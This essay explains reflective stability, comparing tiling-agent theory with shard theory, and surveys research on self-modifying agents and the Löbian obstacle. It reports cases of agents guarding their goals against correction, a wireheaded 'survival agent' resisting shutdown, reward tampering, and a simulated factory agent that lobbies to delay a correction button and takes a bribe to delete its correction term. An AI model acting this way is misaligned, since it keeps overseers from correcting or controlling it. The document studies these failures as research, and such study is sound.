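# Reflective stability in shard theory and in tiling-agent theory

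## What it means for an agent to be stable under reflection

An agent that can inspect and change itself is reflectively stable with respect to one of its features if it could change that feature and does not choose to. Two lines of AI safety research address this property. Tiling-agent theory uses logic and decision theory to work out when an agent will approve only of successors that share its goals. Shard theory is a less formal account of how reward gives rise to values, and it raises the question of whether those values last once the agent starts thinking about them.

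The standard example is a machine that cares only about paperclips. Its utility function, the rule it uses to rank outcomes by giving each a number, counts only paperclips. Suppose a programmer offers it a patch that would make it count staples instead. The machine predicts that it will make a million paperclips with its present code, or a million staples and hardly any paperclips with the patch. It scores both futures before accepting the patch, so it uses its current rule. The staple future scores near zero, and the machine turns the patch down. If the programmer offers a faster route planner for its delivery trucks, the same calculation favours accepting it. The machine is therefore reflectively stable in its goal but not in its route planner.

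Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent stable only "in some regard", meaning that when it can choose how to rewrite itself or what to build, it will construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. A self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own later behaviour, reasoning or goals. A successor is either a later version of the same agent or a new agent that it builds. Theorists mostly treat these two kinds of successor alike, because a machine that rewrites its code faces much the same choice as one that builds a replacement and switches itself off.

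Yudkowsky distinguishes stability from a weaker property, reflective consistency. A feature of an agent is consistent if at least some of the successors the agent would approve have it, and stable if all of them do. His example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a fixed threshold. Satisficing is consistent because a satisficer will approve of building another satisficer. But it is not stable, because a satisficer may also approve of building a maximizer, an agent that always takes the best plan it can find, since the maximizer's results would meet the threshold too.

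Stability under reflection is not necessarily good. A paperclip maximizer that keeps its goal is stable, which is bad for anyone that goal would harm. Stability also doesn't determine which goal an agent will end up with. A staple maximizer would refuse to be changed into a paperclip maximizer as firmly as a paperclip maximizer would refuse the reverse. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for any feature where an AI of one kind wants to stay that kind and an AI of another kind wants to stay the other. If the designers get such a feature wrong at the start, reflection will not correct the mistake.

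### What an agent might keep

An agent can "stay the same" in at least four senses, and it can do so in one sense while changing in another.

The utility function is the simplest. The usual argument that agents will protect it is the one the paperclip machine just ran through.

A decision procedure is the rule that turns a utility function and some beliefs into an action. Satisficing and maximizing are two such rules, so a satisficer that builds a maximizer with the same utility function passes on its goal but not its way of choosing. Causal decision theory, which rates each action by what it would cause, fares worse than satisficing. Yudkowsky thinks a causal decision theorist that could rewrite itself would approve only of something that is not a causal decision theorist, so it fails even the weak test of consistency.

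An agent might also keep its way of reasoning, including the axioms it accepts, the proofs it trusts, and the limits on its search for plans. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives an example in which a designer writes a program that searches for other programs in a loop of exactly 100 rounds. The designer proves that a search of that length can never find a malicious program able to take over the system. If more rounds give better results and the system can edit its own code, it has a motive to raise the limit. Its goal would be unchanged, but the safety proof would no longer apply, because it covers only searches of 100 rounds.

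Lastly, an agent may have a loose set of values, as people do. Someone may care about her friends, her income and being a decent person without having a formula for trading one off against another. Whether her values are still the same after a year of reflection is partly a matter of degree, so stability is harder to define for her than for an agent that values only the number of paperclips.

### Tiling agents

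The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, developed tiling theory out of a worry about AI systems that improve themselves. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the possibility that people will never write a superintelligent program directly, but will instead write a moderately intelligent one that builds or becomes something smarter. The outcome would then depend on how well the first program reasons about its replacement. Existing verification methods could check that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Checking an AI general that has to run a whole war is a different problem, because nobody can list in advance what a good general will do.

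An agent must justify its trust in a successor without predicting the successor's exact actions, because if it could predict them all, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. MIRI's researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why the problem is hard to avoid. Their imaginary agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff. Anything that lets her rearrange the world therefore lets her rearrange herself, and she needs some assurance that her improvements will not damage her original goals.

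Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the first formal work and refined it with others at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares the agents to repeating tiles on a plane. A property tiles when it repeats from agent to successor because each agent approves of a successor that has it. This works like a proof by induction. If the first agent has the property, and any agent with the property approves only of successors that have it, then every later agent has it too, as long as each agent is right about what it is approving. In *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with the research, Abram Demski defines tiling for a set of properties. The set tiles if its presence in both agent and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it.

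Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced the paper's first draft, gives a reason to use formal proof even though no working AI makes its decisions that way. If every rewrite carries its own independent chance of disaster, the total risk grows with each one. At one in a thousand per rewrite (an illustrative figure), an agent that rewrites itself a thousand times has about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. A proof adds no new risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true. Yudkowsky conceded that the content of the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it with an analogy to chess, arguing that a person who cannot say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power has not understood the game, and has no hope of building a program that plays well with limited power.

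One reader replied under the post that there are a vast number of possible models of a self-improving AI, including the Chinese economy, so work on any one of them will almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model is useful even where it fails, because people can then say exactly what it cannot do. That seems right as a defence of doing the mathematics, but it does not show that the results will apply to systems engineers actually build, and MIRI's researchers did not claim that they would. In the abstract included in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares call it unlikely that real agents would act on formal proofs alone, but offer proof as the best model of abstract reasoning then available.

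Demski writes that he knows of no one else who has worked on tiling and still does. He thinks the question matters even if nobody plans to let an AI modify itself, because if the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are "effectively in a fight with it".

### Shards

*Shard Theory*, a series of posts that Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues began in July 2022, treats human beings as the main evidence about how a general intelligence comes to have values that humans can live with. Pope and Turner argue that reinforcement builds values piece by piece, and that the pieces stay tied to the situations in which they formed.

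In their example, a baby is waving its arms more or less at random when some juice from a pouch reaches its tongue. The sugar triggers reward circuitry hardwired by the genome. This circuitry is too crude to recognise a pouch or form the idea of juice, so it strengthens whatever computations were running shortly before the reward. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview by David Udell, another researcher in the programme, suggests a rule it might follow: take the computations of the last 30 seconds, subtract those that were running just before that, and make the remainder more likely to fire again in similar circumstances. Some of what the circuitry strengthens is noise, such as a leg twitch. Twitches do not reliably lead to juice, so later rewards do not keep strengthening them. Reaching for the pouch leads to juice fairly often, and grows stronger each time it does.

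After enough repetitions the baby has a juice-shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that is active in some contexts. Its activation context is the kind of situation in which it influences decisions, here seeing a pouch or something much like it. When the baby sees a pouch, the juice-shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that have led to juice before. When there is no pouch, the shard has little effect. Shards can also combine. If crying tends to bring the pouch within reach, the same process strengthens crying along with reaching, and the activation context widens. Shards don't have to concern food. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, describes a friendship-shard. A friend's smile triggers reward, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to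 it (telling a joke, say), and the person becomes more inclined to spend time with that friend whenever the friend is nearby.

A simple shard is more like a reflex than an agent that plans. Udell thinks that large shards, which can draw on more of the brain's knowledge, behave more like parties to a negotiation. This claim is hard to judge because, at the end of 2022, the programme had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given network. Udell wrote that, on priors, the attempt would probably not succeed.

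The paperclip machine applies a single ranking of outcomes everywhere, while a shard agent's priorities depend on its situation. Udell describes a drinker who carefully avoids bars for weeks and then binges once in front of a drink. In his account, the person's other shards keep the drinking shard inactive by avoiding anything that would activate it, and they lose control when the plan fails. If this person were offered a pill that removes the taste for alcohol, it seems they could accept it at home but refuse it in a bar, though Udell does not take the example this far. We therefore can't say whether such an agent would choose to change without specifying which shards are active when the offer comes.

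Udell describes shards as the form a utility function takes in a trained agent whose brain is far too small to hold a complete ranking of possible worlds. The better the shards negotiate, the more the agent behaves like a maximizer of some blend of them. Shard theorists have proposed that the shards might end their negotiation permanently with an agreement called a values handshake.

Value drift is a change in what an agent values, through training, experience or self-modification. Udell illustrates it with a student who has an offer from a top law school and dislikes her own egoistic streak. Corporate law would repeatedly reward her egoism and so strengthen it. Her other values weigh in favour of declining while they can still affect her decision, even though the salary would serve them well. A maximizer that knew law school would rewrite its utility function would also stay away, for the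 same reason that the paperclip machine refuses the patch, so Udell goes too far in saying that the standard picture, with its fixed utility function, makes the student's choice mysterious. Shard theory does, however, count many more things as patches. If ordinary rewards reshape values, then choosing a school, a job or a circle of friends is already a mild form of self-modification.

Nobody appears to have compared the two notions of stability at length. Demski comes closest. He wants to extend a mathematical model of reasoning, in which a market of traders sets the agent's beliefs, so that the traders also have values, and he remarks in passing that this resembles some ideas in shard theory.

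### Theorems, arguments and observations

Claims about stability also differ in how they are supported. Some are theorems, such as a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) discusses. The result is that a perfect maximizer preserves its goals as long as it anticipates the effects of self-modification when planning and judges possible futures by its current utility function. This does not cover agents that choose badly or have false beliefs about the world, so the 2020 paper studies them.

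Other claims are conditional arguments about what an agent would choose. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that whether an AI will seek to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to self-improve, to grasp the risk from misaligned AI, and to align the improved version. An AI that can build a better version of itself, and sees that the new version might not share its aims, has reason to wait until it can make sure it will, but an AI that learns to self-improve before it sees the danger has no such reason. Salib gives reasons to think the safer orders are much more likely. Even if the argument is valid, its conclusion could still fail for a system that acquires the abilities in a bad order.

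The remaining kind of claim describes an observed tendency. An experimenter gives a trained system a choice, or alters its circumstances, and counts its responses. The experimenter need not assume that the system has a utility function, or even that it is much of an agent. But the results cover only the systems and situations tested, and experimenters may not have offered the change that matters most.

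So a theorem is not automatically worth more than a measurement. A flawless proof about a machine that nobody can build may be less use to an engineer than a rough count of how an existing network behaves. Four questions help to keep such claims comparable:

1. What does the agent preserve: a utility function, a decision procedure, a way of reasoning, or a looser set of values?
2. Which changes are on offer? An agent that turns down one patch to its goals may still accept a new search method, or walk into an environment whose rewards will reshape it.
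3. What does the claim assume about the agent's foresight, its beliefs, and the standard by which it judges the change?
4. How strong is the resulting guarantee: a theorem, a conditional argument or an observed tendency?

The paperclip machine preserves its utility function against a single patch, assuming it foresees what the patch would do and scores the result by its current utility function. The guarantee is a conditional argument, which becomes a theorem once someone states the assumptions mathematically. The law student is trying to preserve something vaguer, a balance among her values, against several years of reward for the wrong things. She has to predict correctly how those years would affect her, and the values that weigh against accepting the offer have to be active on the day she replies. Her guarantee is at best an observed tendency, since many people in her position accept.

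## An agent that can change its own utility function

The paperclip machine rejected the staple patch because it scored both futures by its present goal. A decade before the first draft on tiling agents, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applied the same rule to a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It then searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, and when it finds one, it makes the rewrite. The value of leaving the code alone includes any better rewrites the search might find later, so the machine does not make a small improvement when waiting would be better.

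The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it, but only after proving that the new function is better by the old one's standard. A paperclip machine could adopt the goal of making staples only after proving that the switch would lead to more paperclips, which it normally would not. The machine must also forgo any useful change whose benefit it cannot prove, and this limit becomes more serious when it must trust a successor's reasoning.

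*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims, without proofs, that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's conference talk on the paper, explains the reasoning. When a system changes its own software, it changes everything it will do afterwards, so the benefits of a faster algorithm and the harm from a small error in the goal both continue. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to care about. A system that can foresee this has reason to state its goal clearly and guard it, because its later versions will serve that goal best if they still hold it.

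He allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a real machine has to store its goal physically. The first is a utility function that refers to itself. If a system values the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by overwriting that function. The second is a system so short of memory that it deletes parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent in a conflict that adds a desire for revenge to its goal, even when revenge would harm the agent itself. If it shows the change to a rival, the rival has reason to leave it alone. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and defeated military systems that give up some of their goals to avoid destruction.

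Omohundro thinks the self-referring utility function and the memory shortage are unlikely to occur in practice, which seems fair. The revenge and payment cases are harder to dismiss, because they require only another party that cares what the agent wants.

### Three ways to score a change

Omohundro assumed that an agent would judge a new goal by its old one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what happens if an agent's designers build in some other way of judging. At each time step, their agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is the input from its sensors. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later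 steps count for less.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving each action two parts, something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will use from the next step on. If the agent chooses its current function again, it leaves itself unmodified. In a second version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule that turns its history into an action. Both versions let the agent make any modification at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do, because a guarantee that holds for an agent with unlimited freedom to modify itself also holds for one with less.

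Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *u′* the one that an action would install. Let π be the plan the agent has in mind now, and π′ the policy it would actually follow after the change. *V*(*u*, π) stands for the discounted utility still to come, as scored by *u*, if π chooses the actions. E is an average over the percepts the agent might receive, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. Three kinds of agent then score an action as follows, in a notation slightly simpler than the paper's:

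- Hedonistic: E[*u′* + γ*V*(*u′*, π)]
- Ignorant: E[*u* + γ*V*(*u*, π)]
- Realistic: E[*u* + γ*V*(*u*, π′)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes it will keep following its current plan however it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what the modified agent would do.

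Suppose an agent's present utility function gives one point per diamond, with no discounting. If the agent keeps this function, it will end up with 100 diamonds. If it switches to a function that counts only staples, also at one point each and without discounting, it will end up with 10 diamonds and 500 staples.

| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
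| Hedonistic | 100 | 500 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent compares 100 diamonds, scored by the diamond function, with 500 staples, scored by the staple function. It switches to the staple function because it will be more satisfied afterwards. It would do better still with a utility function that gives every step the maximum score whatever happens, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan scores higher than installing one. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to the constant 1 by typing a certain command instead of a move. After that it has no reason to play good chess, and it only needs to ensure that nobody changes the function back. At worst it becomes what they call a survival agent, which cares only about staying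 switched on to enjoy its score, and which people could find hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

The ignorant agent expects to go on mining diamonds under either goal, so it scores both options at 100. The corresponding theorem is that such an agent assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. Whether it switches therefore depends on how it breaks ties, and if it does switch, it gets the 10 diamonds it failed to predict. The danger is that the agent may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer as having modified itself, and an ignorant agent expects no harm from this beyond the collision.

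The realistic agent refuses to switch because it predicts that switching would leave it with 10 diamonds instead of 100. The theorem for this case shows that if the agent's first policy is the best one by the realistic score, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction, like the argument behind tiling. Suppose the agent's current policy acts optimally by the original utility function, and a possible replacement would act worse after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept at least a small probability, so the replacement has a strictly lower expected score than the current policy. An agent choosing optimally will not install it. Any policy the agent does install must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

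Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified. This guarantee is weak, because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which rates a plan that abandons the diamond goal as highly as one that keeps it. Everitt and colleagues show that for a realistic agent, every optimal plan is safe in this sense.

They concede that it is nearly tautological for a realistic agent to do well by its original utility function, since they define it to maximize that function. The two failures are probably the more useful part of the work, because they show that a designer can get self-modification wrong even when the goal itself is right. The theorem also covers only the agent's own changes to its utility function. A realistic chess agent will not set its utility to 1, but it may still tamper with the program that reports who won. Omohundro describes a similar fault in a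 robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins. It can raise the count without playing, whereas a robot that values actual games won gains nothing by doing so.

### Conditions for keeping a goal

The refusal of the realistic agent rests on three conditions:

1. The agent evaluates futures by its current utility function.
2. It predicts how a change would alter its later behaviour.
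3. The utility function does not itself favour the change.

The hedonistic agent breaks the first condition and the ignorant agent breaks the second. Everitt and colleagues meet the third by assuming what they call modification independence. The utility function may depend on what the agent does in the world and what it perceives, but not on whether the agent has modified itself. The agent's beliefs must also be independent of self-modification, so it cannot expect the world to respond to the modification itself. This assumption excludes all of Omohundro's exceptions. A utility function that refers to itself violates the requirement on utility. In the other cases the agent gains something, such as free memory, money or a rival's caution, because its utility function has changed, which violates the requirement on beliefs.

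Reinforcement learners, programs that learn which actions bring them reward, can break any of these conditions, depending on their design. Everitt and colleagues associate the first failure with learners that optimize each moment's utility as it comes, using whatever utility function they have at that moment. They expect the second in learners with a dualistic view of the world, in which actions affect the environment but never the agent. Such a learner may model a maze accurately without representing the computer it runs on as a physical object. The third condition fails for any learner whose reward increases because it accepts the change.

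Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA adjust their estimates of how much reward each action will bring as they gain experience. Formally, though, each follows a single fixed policy that takes the whole history as its input, and the adjustments are part of that policy. Shard theorists describe how reward gradually strengthens an agent's values. For the same reason, that process would not count as self-modification here, and a proof about explicit rewrites can't rule it out.

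Meeting all three conditions isn't always desirable, since a realistic agent will also defend a goal that its designers got wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, because its present function scores that future higher. It may also disable any built-in exploration, since trying unpromising actions usually lowers expected utility.

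### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent always takes the best available action, which no practical system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, keeps the model of self-modification and relaxes this assumption along with three others. Each imperfection has a size, ε. An agent might be:

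- an imperfect optimizer, whose choices can fall short of the best expected utility by up to ε;
- misaligned, with a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step;
- ignorant of the world, with probabilities for the next percept that are off by up to ε;
- impatient, with a discount factor that gives the future too little weight.

Only imperfect optimization lets misalignment grow over time. The other three agents make the best choices they can by slightly wrong standards, so they avoid changes that would make them worse by those standards. This also preserves their errors, just as a perfect agent preserves its goal. Their losses have the same fixed upper limit whether or not they can modify themselves.

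For the imperfect optimizer, the worst-case loss of future utility at step *t* is ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the most an agent can lose, 1/(1−γ). At the start, a loss that will occur at step *t* is discounted by a factor of γ^(*t*−1), so an agent willing to give up ε today will accept a much larger loss if it comes late enough. If the agent could not modify itself, its choices would stay within ε of the best at every step, but self-modification means it may hand control to a successor that does not meet that standard.

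With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, figures chosen for illustration, the most an agent can still gain at any point is 10. An imperfect optimizer's worst-case loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66. Suppose this agent is offered a patch that does nothing for 66 steps and then replaces its diamond goal with a staple goal, so that it never makes another diamond. The most it could lose is worth slightly less than 0.01 to it today, so it may accept. A perfect optimizer would refuse. With the same γ and ε, a misaligned agent can never lose more than 0.2, and an ignorant one never more than about 1.65. Both limits are higher than the imperfect optimizer's initial loss, but they do not grow over time.

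How much this matters depends on why the designers discount. If they care as little about distant steps as the agent does, they lose less than 0.01 from the patch and can ignore it. If they added discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, they lose everything they wanted after step 66. Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimizer will decline in this way. They give no probability that one will, and list a full probabilistic analysis as future work. Another open question is whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. That knowledge may not help much, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. Still, a nearly perfect agent may nearly preserve its goal at first but not later, so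 the theorem for perfect agents can't be assumed to hold approximately for it.

### Agents that someone pays to change

An agent can also give up its goal without making any mistake. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At the end of step 6, the local people, who have come to dislike petrol cars, press a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulated world. It is also a realistic agent, meaning that it judges its successors by its current reward function.

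Without a correction, the agent spends part of its production capacity on lobbying people to press the button later. Holtman removed this incentive by adding a correction term to the reward function. When people press the button, the term gives the agent the points it would have earned if they had not, and subtracts what it expects to earn afterwards, so the agent gains nothing by changing the timing. Holtman wanted to know whether the agent would preserve the corrected reward function.

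Holtman first let the agent change individual numbers in the function. Before the button press, a petrol car was worth 2 points and an electric car 1. The agent was indifferent to raising the electric car's value to 1.5, because the factory would still make petrol cars. It refused to raise the value to 2, because the two would then tie and its successor might switch to electric cars. It was also indifferent to making petrol cars worth half a point after the button press instead of minus 2, since electric cars would still be worth more. The agent protected its reward function only so far as the function affected its choices. If electric production broke down after that last change in a way the agent had not foreseen, the new agent would build petrol cars where the old one would have stopped, though Holtman did not run this case.

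Holtman then added two hostile creatures to the simulated world. One of them, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. No agent in that world could keep its goal, whatever it did. But the agent doesn't choose this change, so we learn little from the Weasel about what reflection would lead an agent to do.

The Bribal Cat, a more informative case, offers the agent extra petrol cars just before step 3 if it will delete the correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Its successor, which no longer has the correction, starts lobbying at once and delays the button press by three steps. In some runs, where lobbying has a stronger effect, the agent starts lobbying even before the Cat arrives. It predicts that it will take the bribe, and acts so that its successor's behaviour will score as well as possible by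 the reward function it still has.

The agent evaluates the bribe by its current reward function and correctly predicts what its successor will do, so it meets the first two conditions. The third fails because the Cat pays for the modification itself. Likewise, if a trader offered the realistic agent 95 diamonds to adopt the staple goal, it would expect 105 diamonds from accepting (the trader's 95 plus the 10 it would still make) and 100 from refusing. It would accept any offer above 90.

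Designers can make the agent demand more in exchange for a change to its reward function by penalizing any such change. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points, the agent turned down an offer of 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. He warns that too large a penalty creates other problems. In a world as complicated as ours, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from very unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite. It would also be easier to extort. An attacker who demanded two cars and threatened to alter the reward function would get them, even if the threat was not very credible.

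## An agent that must prove its successor is safe

Holtman's agent could foresee everything its successor would do by running a copy of the simulated factory. An agent that builds something smarter than itself can't do this. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) uses formal proof instead. It has a theory T, a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves its goal, and otherwise it does nothing.

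A paperclip machine of this kind might have the goal of filling an order for a thousand paperclips. An outcome either fills the order or doesn't, so the machine doesn't need to rank outcomes. It can switch on its wire cutter once it has proved that this will fill the order. Building a successor, a faster machine with the same goal and the same rule about proofs, is also an action, so the parent needs a proof for that too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff count a successor that does nothing as harmless, so the parent only has to prove that if the successor acts, its action will fill the order.

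### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The Vingean principle rules out predicting the successor's actions and checking each one in advance. In a formal model, the parent may prove that every action the successor takes will have some property, but the proof may not depend on knowing which actions the successor will take.

In the abstract of their 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares argue that theoretical work on self-improving agents should use models that reflect this principle, and that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not. An agent in that model knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so if it knows its successor's code, it also knows what the successor will do in any given situation, however clever the successor is.

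Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, had already designed an agent that respects the principle by dividing the work between two programs, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester may be extremely clever, and nobody has to trust it. It uses the agent's latest observation to propose an action, with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as a default action chosen by the designers. The verifier, which is much simpler, checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. If the default is to do nothing, and T's theorems are true, the agent's choices never have lower expected utility than doing nothing.

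When such an agent considers building another of the same design, it can ignore the new suggester and reason only about the new verifier. It has to prove three things:

1. The expected utility of building the successor is the average utility of what the successor then does, with an allowance for accidents that stop it from working as designed.
2. If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the parent's default.
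3. Whatever the successor observes, the action it takes will be at least as good as its own default.

The first two are facts about the world, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove them. The third seems to follow from the design, because the successor departs from its default only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

### From "T proves X" to X

The paperclip machine needs the same reasoning. Written out, it goes like this:

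1. The parent can read the successor's code, so T proves that the successor acts only after finding a proof in T that its action will fill the order.
2. It follows in T that, for any action the successor takes, T proves the sentence "this action will fill the order".
3. The parent needs T to prove that the action will fill the order.

The step from line 2 to line 3 requires the principle that if T proves X, then X. A mathematician who believes T's axioms would readily take this step, but the parent acts only on what T proves, so the principle has to be a theorem of T.

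The problem would not arise if the parent had the successor's proof, because it could check the proof and, having the same axioms, reach the same conclusion. The principle matters for proofs that the parent hasn't seen, and a smarter successor will find many of those. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong (an online forum for this kind of research), describes trust between agents with the same axioms as the earlier agent's ability to prove that any later agent's conclusions will be true.

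### Löb's theorem

A theory that contains enough arithmetic can describe its own proofs, because logicians can give every sentence and proof a code number. Let □X be the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves X. The principle the parent needs is then □X → X. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □X → X only if it can also prove X, in which case the principle adds nothing.

The argument relies on three facts about T:

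- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, since checking a proof is a routine calculation.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then X". Gödel's methods supply such a sentence, and T proves that L is equivalent to □L → X. Now assume that T proves □X → X.

1. Anyone with a proof of L could turn it into a proof of □L → X, because the two are equivalent. T can prove this, so T proves □L → □(□L → X).
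2. T also proves □L → □□L. Combining this with the previous line, T proves □L → □X.
3. Since T proves □X → X, it proves □L → X.
4. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L → X and □L, T proves X.

Löb's theorem applies to every sentence X, so if T could prove □X → X for all of them, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The paperclip machine could then prove that melting down its wire cutter will fill the order. When X is 0 = 1, □X → X means that T never proves a contradiction, so Löb's theorem includes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

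This is the Löbian obstacle. A proof-based agent can't use the argument above to approve a successor that reasons in the same theory, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine has the same problem with a successor that uses the machine's own theory. The obstacle blocks even obviously safe changes, and it does so even when all of T's theorems are true. This makes it more serious than losing a few complicated improvements that are safe but have no proof of safety, which designers could tolerate.

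### Leaving the task to the next agent

Self-trust goes wrong even in an informal argument without Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or find an argument for waiting because a still later self will press it. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

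Each agent's conclusion would be true if the next agent's were. A proof by induction has a first case that stands on its own, but here every case depends on a later one and there is no last case. A deadline would provide a last case. If only a press by step 10 counted, the agent at step 10 would have to press, and the agent at step 9 could safely leave the job to it. But a deadline would not fix a theory that proves its own reliability, because Löb's theorem applies whatever the goal is.

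An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does press the button if pressing is its default. It can't prove that its later self is trustworthy, so it can't justify waiting. The Löbian obstacle is helpful here, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that any method of avoiding it must not bring the paradox back. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but their system had the paradox in almost the same form.

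### A chain of five agents

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give each parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers. T1 adds to T0 axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same kind of axioms about T1, and so on. None of these theories asserts that everything it proves is true, so Löb's theorem causes no contradiction.

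Suppose that agent A uses T4 and wants to start a line of successors, B, C, D and E.

| Agent | Theory | Whose proofs it can trust | What it can't prove, though its parent could |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T4 | T3 and below | (no parent) |
| B | T3 | T2 and below | T3 is consistent |
| C | T2 | T1 and below | T2 is consistent |
| D | T1 | T0 | T1 is consistent |
| E | T0 | None of these theories | T0 is consistent |

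A can approve B because B acts only on proofs in T3, and T4 has axioms stating that what T3 proves is true. This also covers B's choice of successor, since B needs a proof before it can build C. B can approve C in the same way, but it could not approve a copy of itself, because it lacks the axioms about T3. D has axioms only about T0, and E, which D builds, has none. E can still run the wire cutter and fill the order, but it can't approve a successor that reasons in T0 or anything stronger.

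The agents also get worse at mathematics, although the method is meant to build smarter successors. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. D can prove this for every hydra, while E can prove it for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once.

A longer chain allows more rewrites before the agent runs out of levels. Fallenstein and Soares start with T7, on top of ZFC, and get seven rewrites. They also treat leaving the code alone as a rewrite into an identical agent, so an agent can use up levels without ever changing. If it had to justify its next decision this way once a second, a million levels would last less than twelve days.

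Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help either. A theory might have axioms stating that everything provable in T0, T1, T2 and so on is true. An agent with this theory could approve a successor at any of those levels, but that level would have a finite number, and each later successor would need a lower one. The levels could be extended using larger infinite numbers, called ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

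### Theories that do not run down

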